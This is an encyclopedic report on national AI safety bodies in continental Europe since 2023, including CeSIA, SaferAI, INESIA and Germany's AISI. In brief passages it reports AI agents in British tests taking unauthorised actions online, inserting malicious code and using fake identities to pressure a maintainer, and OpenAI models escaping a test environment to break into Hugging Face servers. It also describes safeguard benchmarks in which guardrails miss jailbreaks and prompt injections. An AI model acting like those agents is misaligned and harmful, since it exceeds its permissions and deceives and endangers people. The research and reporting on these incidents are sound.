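# National AI safety organisations in continental Europe since 2023

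## What a national AI safety organisation is, and how Europe stood in 2023

National AI safety organisations work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence from within one country. Some belong to the state and advise its ministers. Others are volunteer groups or nonprofits with a few employees. The British government launched the first state institute of this kind in November 2023. France and Germany have since set up their own institutes, Spain has an agency that supervises AI, and private groups work in Paris and in several countries of Central and Northern Europe.

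Most of these bodies deal with frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Their basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. To evaluate a model before its release, or with its safeguards reduced, testers need model access, which the developer must grant. Some bodies have legal powers they can use with developers, while others rely on voluntary cooperation.

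### Four kinds of body

A state evaluation institute, or AI safety institute (AISI), tests models and reports its findings to its government. It usually has no power over the companies. Drawing on the British experience, Wählisch (2026) argues in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that an institute may discover a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the developer strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit the model for more tests. Companies take part voluntarily, and Wählisch adds that criticising a provider too forcefully puts an institute's future access at risk.

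A regulator enforces a law, and companies must answer it. Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, each member state has such authorities. Germany gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency for energy and telecommunications networks, through a law that came before parliament on 11 June 2026, according to *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) by the digital industry association Bitkom. A regulator's powers also make it an uncomfortable partner for a laboratory. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer with an unreleased model needs to know whether it is dealing with a scientific partner or with an office that may later gain enforcement powers.

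The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has a safety unit that evaluates models and also enforces the AI Act's rules for them. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, a survey of the institutes that existed around the end of 2024, treats it as the only one with regulatory authority.

A staffed nonprofit has no official mandate and no right to access anyone's models. It relies largely on grants and works through research, teaching, publicity and advice to officials. One example is the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris. When it introduced itself in English, some months before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, CeSIA had eight employees, three freelancers and numerous volunteers. It taught accredited university courses and was helping to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

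A volunteer group has no paid staff. It usually focuses on field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people who may later work on AI safety elsewhere. It does this through reading groups, courses and talks. Such groups are easy to start and can lapse just as easily. CeSIA counted four in Latin America that were started or revived during a single bootcamp in Brazil in July 2024.

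Organisations do not always fit one of these categories. AISI Deutschland, the German institute, has no regulatory task, but Pralle and colleagues point out that in its first phase it draws on the capacities of the Bundesnetzagentur and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), both of which have enforcement powers.

### Safety and security

In English usage, AI safety concerns harm that comes from a system's own errors or behaviour, such as a medical program overlooking a tumour. AI security concerns attacks and misuse, such as a criminal stealing a model or getting it to write malicious software.

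German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security. The ministries behind the German institute got round this by using English. The SI in AISI Deutschland stands for "Security and Safety Institute", according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). Of the two founding agencies, the BSI handles security, the protection of AI systems and their data against attack and misuse, and the Bundesnetzagentur handles safety. The news agency illustrated safety with a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour on an X-ray. Almost three months earlier, Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* had described the institute's safety work as ensuring that models do not become dangerous for humanity. Those are very different assignments, and an institute that dealt only with failures like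 the car's and the medical AI's would hardly need access to frontier models.

CeSIA explains that "safety" usually becomes *sécurité* in French and "security" becomes *sûreté*, the reverse of what an English reader would expect, so the centre's English name is the French Center for AI Safety. But *sécurité* can also mean protection against attack, as it does in the full name of ANSSI, the state's cybersecurity agency. Readers have to work out from context which sense *sécurité de l'IA* has in a French document.

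Besides the problem of translation, English-speaking governments have changed their own terms. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and, as Wählisch notes, gave more weight to national security and competitiveness.

Some events belong under both headings. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and set up fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not actively monitored what they did. If the attempt had succeeded, the result would have been a security breach caused by the system's own behaviour.

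### Bletchley and the British institute

Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union discussed these risks at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which they agreed and the UK government published, describes particular risks at the "frontier" of AI from deliberate misuse and from unintended problems in controlling the models. The governments undertook, among other things, to develop "relevant public sector capability", which left each free to decide whether it wanted a new institute.

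France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine attended from continental Europe. Of the EU's 27 member states, 21 took part only through the Union.

Britain used the Bletchley summit to launch what the government, in a statement to the UK Parliament, called the world's first AI Safety Institute. Continental Europe had nothing comparable. The German Aerospace Center, DLR (2022), had opened an Institute for AI Safety and Security in Ulm and Sankt Augustin a year earlier, but its research was on reliable AI for industry, in fields such as transport, aerospace and energy. Spain had approved the statute of its supervisory agency in August 2023, and the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. In mid-2024, the Atlantic Council's list of governments that had created institutes since Bletchley named Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore. The only entry from continental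 Europe was the EU's AI Office, with its safety unit.

The British AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), became the template. It puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. DSIT (2026) reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period this covers. Digital Watch put the American institute's budget at $10 million and the EU AI Office's set-up funding at €46.5 million, both as of 2024.

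German advocates admire how the London institute works as well as its funding. In its position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, the association Bitkom counts over 250 technical and other employees in London and asks for a German institute that works like a start-up inside the government. It would hire quickly, pay outside the civil service scales and, before anything else, appoint a technical head whose reputation will attract the rest of the team. Bitkom believes companies voluntarily share unreleased models because they benefit from the testers' competence, so good research helps an institute gain access.

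Events in autumn 2026 challenged the theory. In September the White House reportedly asked American laboratories to hold back new models from British testers until US agencies finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption in access at 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but the British institute wrote that month that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model.

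Britain was again testing the latest AI models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in October, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that testing would continue, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot count on any arrangement being permanent. Nobody had suggested that British scientists had become less competent. Good research may persuade a company, but it does not bind the government the company operates under, and any continental institute built on the British model has the same weakness.

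### The Seoul Statement of Intent

Later founders cite the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the EU adopted at the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. From continental Europe, France, Germany and Italy signed. Spain, the Netherlands and Switzerland, which had all attended the Bletchley summit, did not. The signatories commended efforts to create or expand public institutions for AI safety, listed ways these institutions might share methods and information, and stated an ambition to link them in an international network, which was formed the same year.

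None of this set a deadline or a budget, and the verbs are mild. The UK government published the Statement as an annex to the Seoul Declaration, in which the leaders went a little further. They "support" efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions, "including supervisory bodies", so a regulator would qualify as well as a laboratory.

Commentators in Germany have read more into it. Bitkom calls it an explicit commitment to support building institutes, and Pralle and colleagues say Berlin has kept its word by creating the German institute. The National Security Council decided to create it on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit.

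### Who does what under the AI Act

The AI Act divides supervision between Brussels and the member states. The AI Office in Brussels supervises how companies meet their duties as providers of general-purpose models, which are the underlying programs that can serve many purposes. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for AI systems in their own countries. An AI system is a product built with a model, such as software that reads X-rays in a hospital.

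Neither has the task of assessing what a new frontier model means for a particular state's security. Pralle and colleagues stress that national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the Union's market, without regard to how exposed a single country may be. The French and German institutes work on this question alongside the Act, but without the powers it grants.

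### Timeline

The state bodies and CeSIA appeared in the order below. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, another French nonprofit, was one of CeSIA's advisers when it introduced itself, so SaferAI was already active by then. The date for AISI Deutschland is its official start in Berlin. According to Invest in Berlin, the city's investment portal, the digital and interior ministries founded the institute jointly.

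| Date | Body | Country | Kind | Founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AESIA, the agency for the supervision of AI | Spain | Regulator | Spanish government |
| November 2023 | AI Security Institute (until 2025 AI Safety Institute) | United Kingdom | State evaluation institute | British government |
| January 2024 | EU AI Office | European Union | Regulator with its own evaluation unit | European Commission |
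| March 2024 | CeSIA | France | Staffed nonprofit | Private founders, among them Alexandre Variengien |
| January 2025 | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and *sécurité* | France | State evaluation institute | French government |
| August 2026 | AISI Deutschland | Germany | State evaluation institute | Federal digital and interior ministries |

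## CeSIA and SaferAI: nonprofit centres in France

CeSIA and SaferAI both grew out of EffiSciences, a French nonprofit that began among students in January 2022 and aimed to direct scientific research towards the century's most pressing problems. Jérémy Andréoletti, one of the founders, was a doctoral student in evolutionary biology at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris and also helped to start a group there for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In a profile on the movement's forum, Andréoletti says that it is difficult to build an organisation in one's free time. By June 2023 EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers and 4 employees, who worked on biological risks and climate change as well as AI.

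### Bootcamps and university courses

The AI unit's most successful programme was ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good), a ten-day camp where two teachers train 16 to 20 people at a lodge in the countryside. Trainees first spend about seven hours a day programming. They start with PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, then build a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch. They also learn some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and some interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In the evenings they attend talks and read about AI risk, and they spend the last days on small projects. The organisers took much of the technical material from MLAB, a longer and costlier bootcamp. They shortened it to ten days, at about €900 a participant, because they thought the main benefit of a camp was getting people started.

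In *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, Dana, Segerie and Berthet reviewed the unit's first year. They counted 16 of the 36 participants in two French camps as highly involved in AI safety afterwards. They also estimated that the camps had led to work equivalent to 7.4 full-time people that would not otherwise have been done. That estimate depends on the organisers' own guess at what the participants would have done without the camps, and people who give up ten days for an AI safety camp are probably already interested in the subject. The comparison with the unit's other activities is more informative, since the same people judged them all by the same standard. Two hackathons, which together cost about €12,000, drew some 150 students and produced three highly involved people. Talks reached 250 students, of whom about ten stayed in touch. Four self-study groups did little for their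 members' skills, and those that worked remotely soon stopped meeting.

The Turing Seminar, a university course of ten two-hour sessions, earned students credit at ENS Ulm in Paris, at ENS Paris-Saclay and in the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning that trains many of France's AI researchers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who headed the AI unit, was the main teacher. The sessions covered the current abilities of AI systems, then the ways they might cause disaster, then interpretability. Of the forty students who attended in the first year, five wanted to train further and two agreed to teach the course the next year. Dana and colleagues admitted that the seminar had not been an efficient way of drawing people in, but they valued it because it strengthened their standing with the universities.

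CeSIA has since made stronger claims about the course. When CeSIA launched, it called the seminar the only accredited course in France on the safety of general-purpose AI and, with a question mark, the first in continental Europe since 2022. In a 2026 curriculum vitae, Segerie calls it the first in the EU, without the question mark.

Many of the seminar's best students wanted an internship in France but could not find one in AI safety, and Dana and colleagues described the existing routes into research as "clogged". For the following year they planned to offer internships and spend more time on AI governance, and they looked into opening a research laboratory in Paris. They still expected to leave the last step, promoting concrete policy measures, to other organisations.

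### The founding of CeSIA

Within a year, CeSIA changed its position on public advocacy. It announced on its fundraising page at Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, that advocacy had not been a priority before but would now be a core activity. The page names EffiSciences as the centre's founder and dates it to May 2024, whereas the launch post gives March. The dates would both fit if the team began work in March and appeared under EffiSciences' name in May. CeSIA also used EffiSciences' legal status at first. Florent Berthet, who ran EffiSciences and became CeSIA's head of operations, told a potential donor to give to EffiSciences until CeSIA had registered as a separate nonprofit.

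Segerie became executive director. Alexandre Variengien, an interpretability researcher, led research, Manuel Bimich led strategy, and Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, became part-time scientific director. They budgeted about $338,000 for the first twelve months, including $212,000 for salaries.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, asked on the Manifund page why such a small, new organisation wanted to do advocacy, research and field-building, and whether it worried about spreading itself too thin. Berthet conceded the point and said the team might have to narrow its work later, but first wanted to find out which activities had the most effect. Berthet also argued that the activities helped one another, because the courses and camps brought in volunteers, of whom CeSIA had more than 15, and the technical project needed only a few people and helped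 it gain access to public institutions.

CeSIA's scope has since narrowed considerably. ML4Good became a separate organisation under Nia Gardner. *ML4Good*, an April 2026 entry on the AI Alignment Forum by the user Jack_S, describes it as a field-building body in its own right. When CeSIA launched, it counted about a dozen repeats of the camp, and Segerie now gives more than 20, across Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. Segerie also claims that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety through CeSIA and ML4Good. This is harder to assess, because the team counted "more than 30" people in mid-2024 and Segerie does not explain the later number in the curriculum vitae.

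CeSIA had eight employees at its launch, and Segerie now leads a team of seven. He divides its work into efforts to influence policy in France, in the EU and through international agreements. In *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, CeSIA introduced itself to newsletter readers as a nonprofit for training, research and information. By February 2026 it was calling itself an independent think-tank that also analyses public policy and makes strategic recommendations. That spring it advertised for a head of communications, an operations manager and a head of policy analysis. The head of policy analysis would give private briefings to decision-makers, among other duties, according to CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*.

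Teaching continues alongside the policy work. Segerie, Markov Grey and others expanded the Turing Seminar's lecture notes into a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. By Segerie's count, more than 1,000 students have used it.

### BELLS

CeSIA's main technical project is a test for safeguards, the programs that monitor a large language model (LLM). Companies that offer chatbots often add a safeguard, also called a supervisor or guardrail, which reads what users type and what the model answers and flags anything that looks wrong. Most evaluations examine the model, but in *BELLS* (Benchmarks for the Evaluation of LLM Safeguards), Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for examining the safeguard.

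Dorn and colleagues sorted the tests by how familiar the danger is. The first group uses existing collections of well-known failures so that developers can compare safeguards. The second tests safeguards on new kinds of failure to see whether they generalise. The third covers newer designs, such as autonomous agents or several models working together, for which no safeguard yet exists. Dorn and colleagues built the first test in the third group from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which an agent can gain points by unethical means.

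The result that CeSIA publicised concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Every safeguard in the comparison detected fewer than 34.2% of the jailbreaks in at least one collection, missing roughly two thirds or more. This is each product's worst result, and its average may be much better. But the worst case matters more to a company under attack, because attackers can try different types of jailbreak until one works.

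Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn continued this work in 2025 with *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. The paper's most awkward finding for the industry, as reported in *BELLS-O* (2026), the successor to the original benchmark, was that a general-purpose model did better than commercial supervisors when researchers simply asked it whether a query was harmful. *BELLS-O*, none of whose authors sells guardrails, compares 33 systems from 17 developers. It ranks them separately on screening users' messages, screening the model's answers, and catching jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. It also compares cost and delay, which earlier comparisons had ignored and which matter to anyone who must check every message.

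CeSIA has always treated this research as a way to support its presentations on risk. It wrote at its launch that technical work helps by "creating new narratives" for them, and here the narrative was that safeguards are "full of holes". The research has held up, although this aim might reasonably lead readers to suspect that CeSIA would look for alarming results. CeSIA's team published the design, the OECD included BELLS in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and later work added a finding with a practical remedy.

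### Red lines

CeSIA began its outreach by advising or giving interviews to nine French YouTubers. One of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month, and CeSIA calculated that almost 10% of French YouTube users had seen it. That calculation counts every view as a different person and every viewer as French, so the true share was lower, though still large for a French-language video on AI risk.

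The centre then moved from explaining risks to calling for prohibitions. It started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on what no one may do with AI anywhere. Segerie lists more than 200 signatories, including 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, presented the call at the UN General Assembly, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio drew attention to it at the Security Council. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a model treaty on advanced AI. CeSIA helped write its section on red lines, which gives autonomous cyberweapons, help with weapons of mass destruction and the circumvention of human control as examples.

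CeSIA argues for binding rules largely on the grounds that voluntary ones are weak. After the New Delhi summit of February 2026, it reported in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that the final declaration uses the word "voluntary" 15 times. It wants an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards and sends inspectors, to check that countries respect common red lines. CeSIA concedes that data centres are not nuclear plants but thinks some of the inspection methods would carry over, though it does not specify which.

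The political obstacle is larger. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the Trump administration in New Delhi, "totally" rejected global governance of AI. CeSIA replied that other countries can move ahead without the United States, and pointed to the French presidency of the G7 and to Switzerland, which will host the next summit in 2027. Those governments cannot inspect American laboratories, though they can write rules for their own markets.

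In Europe, CeSIA campaigns for enforcement of the AI Act. On 9 July 2026 it wrote to the president of the European Commission, together with six other organisations and with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act. They asked the Commission to use the powers it would gain on 2 August over providers of general-purpose models, including the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

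*Attachez vos ceintures*, the newsletter in which CeSIA explained the letter, compares AI with aviation. European rules for large aircraft require any single failure that could bring down the plane to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and officials check that the manufacturer has complied. AI developers assess their own models against limits they set themselves. CeSIA blames this gap for the daily AI incidents. Its leading example does not quite fit, because the two OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's internal evaluations, before an inspection ahead of sale would have taken place. The comparison also assumes that somebody can estimate how likely an AI model is to cause a disaster, and nobody yet has a method as dependable as the aircraft engineers'.

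In September 2026 Mistral, the leading French developer, rejected calls for a pause and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exploiting recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. Two months earlier, CeSIA had responded to the general complaint about regulation by arguing that the AI Act's duties fall on only a handful of frontier providers, apply equally to foreign and European firms, and could help the industry as safety standards helped aviation. This is a fair reply for the thousands of firms that only use AI, but it offers less to Mistral, which wants to be a frontier provider.

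### The OpinionWay poll

To show that it had public support, CeSIA commissioned a survey on AI risk from the polling company OpinionWay and published the results in spring 2026 as *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*. Only 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it temporarily. Most (62%) thought AI should be "primarily oriented towards safety, rights and ethics", while 21% favoured "performance and innovation". Respondents were also concerned about AI helping to design chemical or biological weapons (78%) and about losing control over some systems (75%). Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban AI uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights.

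CeSIA's article gives no sample size, no interview dates and only fragments of the questions, which makes the findings difficult to judge. The two shares it reports for the headline question add up to 50%. It leaves out the other half of the respondents, who must have chosen something in between or had no opinion. The question on orientation presented safety and performance as alternatives, although people can want both.

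Two other French polls from 2026 help fill the gap. KultureGeek's *Deux Français sur trois utilisent l'IA, selon un sondage* covers a survey by the institute Elabe for the Hauts-de-France region. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* covers a poll for Politico, in which the British institute Public First interviewed 2,094 adults in France online between 13 and 15 September.

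| Poll | For restraint | Against restraint |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionWay for CeSIA, spring 2026 | 42% would slow AI sharply or pause it | 8% would speed it up |
| Elabe for Hauts-de-France, June 2026 | 46% want strong regulation even if it slows innovation | 10% see no need for regulation for now |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 48.3% would pause the most advanced models | 33.4% would continue developing them |

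The left-hand figures are fairly close, even though the pollsters worded the question very differently. Somewhat under half of the French want restraint at some cost, and CeSIA's 42% is the lowest of the three figures. The right-hand figures depend on the alternative offered. Few people choose to accelerate, but a third would carry on rather than pause. Opinion is closer still on the question French politicians face. According to Clubic, 42.6% would accept France falling behind in return for safer and more responsible AI, and 40.2% would not. The French do lean towards caution, but CeSIA's statement that the issue unites them "against" faster AI is too strong.

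CeSIA openly wants to use the poll to exploit the gap between what citizens want and what institutions do, which it calls "large, and underexploited" in a recruitment post, *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*.

### Advising the state

In its launch post, CeSIA also said it was advising the government on setting up a national laboratory for AI evaluation, a French counterpart to the British institute. It had held round tables with the data protection authority CNIL, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the national metrology laboratory LNE, and it claimed close links with LNE, which it expected to set up the laboratory. The state created such a body, INESIA, in early 2025.

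That forecast was half right. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA : l'INESIA précise ses missions* names the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise and the secretariat-general for defence and national security as INESIA's steering bodies. The institute's four members are all public bodies: LNE, ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital platforms.

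None of this rules out informal advice, which organisation charts rarely show, but the evidence for it comes from CeSIA itself. Segerie's detailed curriculum vitae lists 11 citations of CeSIA in the report on the consultation before the 2025 Paris summit and two presentations at the Senate, one of them in front of the minister for AI, but no part in founding INESIA. The safest reading is that CeSIA talked to officials while they were planning the institute, but nobody outside CeSIA has shown that the conversations changed the plan.

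### SaferAI

Siméon Campos, a co-founder of EffiSciences, started SaferAI in 2023. It too is a French nonprofit, and it works only on risk management, meaning how a company identifies what could go wrong with its product, estimates how likely and how bad it would be, and decides what to do about it. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, described its clients and audiences as governments, state AI institutes and companies. Campos was still running SaferAI in mid-2025. The OECD now lists Henry Papadatos as managing director and Campos as a founder and board member.

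SaferAI is best known for grading AI companies. Andrew Chow's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported the first round for TIME in October 2024, when Elon Musk's xAI came last. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covers the second, from July 2025. For the second round, SaferAI's staff read the frontier safety frameworks that the companies had published that year, which set out how a developer will handle the risks of its most capable models. They marked each framework against 65 criteria, such as whether the company lets outsiders test its models and whether it discloses how often it runs its own tests. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention it, and 100% if the company had put exemplary measures in place.

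No company came close to strong risk management, not even Anthropic, which emphasizes safety. Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in the first round, but Meta overtook it in the second. DeepMind objected that the ratings did not account for all its safety work.

The objection has some force, because SaferAI's staff rate published frameworks and can credit only what a company has chosen to write down. A company can therefore raise its rating by publishing a better document, and the ratings alone cannot show whether Meta's engineers were doing anything differently in 2025. Campos told Semafor that some companies had at first not even written down their plans, so a written plan was already a big step. The Future of Life Institute reached a similar overall verdict in its own assessment, released the same day, which found the major developers' handling of risk poor or at best adequate.

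SaferAI also helps to write the kind of rules it grades, and co-wrote the risk management framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Drafting documents for firms in the industry it rates gives SaferAI a conflict of interest to manage, as financial rating agencies found when they advised clients on the products they were grading.

SaferAI's standards work reaches further, because the AI Act states duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows the official European standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the law. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, write these standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. James Gealy, SaferAI's head of standardisation, previously spent fifteen years in the space industry. According to the OECD's profile, Gealy supports the committee's work, in particular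 the future standard on AI risk management, and the parallel work at the international bodies ISO and IEC. Campos is also an expert at both the European and international levels. Patience and technical knowledge matter in such committees, which meet out of public view, and industry can usually send far more people than charities can.

SaferAI is trying to quantify AI risk, a problem that the comparison with aviation leaves out. Malcolm Murray, its head of research and a former manager at the consultancy Gartner, leads the work, which starts with the help that language models could give to cyberattackers. If the method succeeds, regulators could set a risk limit for AI as they do for aircraft.

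Donors have had doubts about SaferAI similar to Nanda's about CeSIA. Adam Gleave, who recommended a grant through Manifund, praised SaferAI for quickly becoming a reputable source on risk management. But he warned that rapid growth under inexperienced leaders would strain management, and that combining standards, ratings and direct policy advice, though complementary, added to the strain. SaferAI planned to try a more focused approach over the following six months.

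### Why one milieu produced several organisations

The people behind the two centres knew each other well and do not seem to have quarrelled. Campos helped Dana and colleagues with their 2023 account of the AI unit, and later advised CeSIA. The division of labour probably came about through timing. In 2023 EffiSciences was still a teaching organisation that meant to leave policy to others, so anyone from that circle who wanted to start work immediately on company practices or technical standards had a reason to set up a new organisation. By the time CeSIA took up advocacy a year later, SaferAI was already established in that area.

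SaferAI hired experienced people from aviation and space, consulting and international organisations, because standards committees and company risk officers expect that background. CeSIA drew on former students and volunteers, who were well suited to work on courses, videos and campaigns.

The shortage of jobs that Dana and colleagues had complained about probably played a part too. EffiSciences trained more people than French laboratories would hire for AI safety work, and some of them founded their own organisations. Tom David, who also helped with the 2023 account, later co-founded two more, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Tom David*: PRISM Eval, which tests the safety of frontier models, and the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on international cooperation over the control of general-purpose AI. Segerie lists the GPAI Policy Lab among the places where former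 ML4Good trainees now work.

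## INESIA: the French state's institute

Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI and digital affairs, announced the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, ten days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. The government founded the institute "without creating a new legal structure", according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). Instead, four existing public bodies would work together under the INESIA name, steered by two government offices.

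The Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, had recommended something similar to INESIA in April 2023, before the summit and before any country had a state institute for AI safety. After Britain, the United States and Singapore announced theirs, the think tank's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* said that France was now behind. It proposed that the state set up an evaluation centre in 2024, bringing together the people and organisations already working on the subject. The centre would prepare the way for a permanent authority to assess the most advanced AI and help companies manage their risks. INESIA looks much like that centre, set up about a year later than proposed. Its programme for 2026 and 2027 does not include the authority.

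The summit probably determined when France set up INESIA. France was about to host the governments that had signed the Seoul Statement with it eight months earlier, and several of them already had institutes. Campus France reports that the government wanted INESIA to let the country "play a full role" in the international network of these institutes.

### The claim to be first in Europe

In February 2025, days before the summit, Prime Minister François Bayrou called INESIA "une première en Europe" in the foreword to the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l’IA* (2025). Taken literally, this is wrong, because Britain had opened its institute fifteen months earlier. The French state knew the British institute well, since one of INESIA's future members had signed a partnership with it in February 2024.

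The claim also needs qualifying within the EU. The AI Office in Brussels, with its testing unit, was a year old when Chappaz made the announcement. In July 2025 it was one of three members of the international network that ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Spain's agency is also older than INESIA, although it is a regulator.

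France can fairly be called the first EU member state with its own institute for evaluating advanced AI. Germany followed nineteen months later. A national institute matters because the EU's AI Office works for the Union and leaves national security to the member states.

### The members and the offices that steer them

ANSSI protects the state and essential companies against computer attacks. It includes CERT-FR, the state's response team for such attacks. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) lists ministries, regulators, standards bodies and the Paris prosecutors among the agency's partners. ANSSI leads INESIA's work on attacks against AI products.

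Inria, the national research institute for digital science, has the researchers. Its head, Bruno Sportisse, describes its role in INESIA as a lasting priority and an example of how public research is changing direction.

LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing, had specialised in measuring AI systems for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations when INESIA opened, according to LNE (2025). These covered language processing, image processing and robotics. Little of that experience can have involved frontier models, which hardly existed for most of the period. But LNE knows how to design tests whose results other laboratories can reproduce, and the results of many language model evaluations still can't be reproduced.

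PEReN employs data scientists who help French regulators examine online platforms and their algorithms.

The steering offices come from different parts of the government. The secretariat-general for defence and national security (SGDSN) works for the prime minister, coordinates security policy between ministries and supervises ANSSI. The directorate-general for enterprise (DGE) belongs to the economy ministry and looks after French business. The security side of the state is therefore represented among both the steering offices and, through ANSSI, the members. This fits the institute's name, in which *sécurité* can mean security, but its work also covers safety, including the reliability of AI systems.

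The SGDSN gives INESIA a route to the president and senior ministers because it prepares the defence councils, where they settle matters such as nuclear deterrence and intelligence. In October 2026 President Macron devoted one of these councils entirely to AI. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* reported that the Élysée ranked AI with space and nuclear technology as a strategic field. Nothing public shows whether INESIA's findings were presented at the council, but the people who steer the institute were in a position to present them.

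### The partnership between Inria and the British institute

France began cooperating with Britain on AI safety a year before INESIA existed. On 29 February 2024 Michelle Donelan, the British science and technology secretary, and Sylvie Retailleau, the French research minister, met in London and announced a partnership between Inria and the British AI Safety Institute. Its purpose was "to jointly support the safe and responsible development of AI technology", according to the UK government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024). Britain had already made similar agreements with the American institute and the government of Singapore.

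The ministers also announced £800,000 of new money that day to help British and French researchers in any field of science apply together for grants, such as those of the EU's Horizon Europe programme. This was not the budget of the AI safety partnership, for which the press release gives no sum, project or deadline. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration* is one sentence long and states that the two institutes "are partnering to advance AI safety research".

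The partnership has left hardly any public trace since, and no well-known paper or test carries its name. It may have helped researchers on both sides get to know one another, which would be useful, but outsiders can't check this. The two countries' first visible joint testing came a year later, through the international network.

### What France supplied to the joint tests

The network published the results of a joint exercise for the Paris summit. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, most of which examined whether tests of a model's safeguards give the same results in ten languages, including French. Britain ran a separate part on cybersecurity, which used a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that France had developed for its own use.

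The British testers ran the French benchmark's 13,000 prompts on Mistral Large, a model made by the French company Mistral. They ran each prompt ten times, for a total of 130,000 samples, because a language model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. They also ran Cybench, a public collection of 40 hacking tasks, ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for a total of 800 samples. Both tests limited each attempt to 100 messages.

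The sets differ in kind as well as size. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the Cybench tasks as "agentic", meaning the model must work through several steps by itself, and the French items as prompts related to cybersecurity. A large set of prompts is good for testing what a model knows or will explain, while a few long tasks come closer to showing whether it could carry out an attack.

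The network published no scores for the French benchmark. It warned against taking the tests as a sign that any model was safe or unsafe, since they were meant to improve the testing method. In a pilot the previous November, the institutes had each prompted the models differently and lost time reconciling the results. For the cybersecurity tests, they agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software, which made the results quicker to review and easier to compare.

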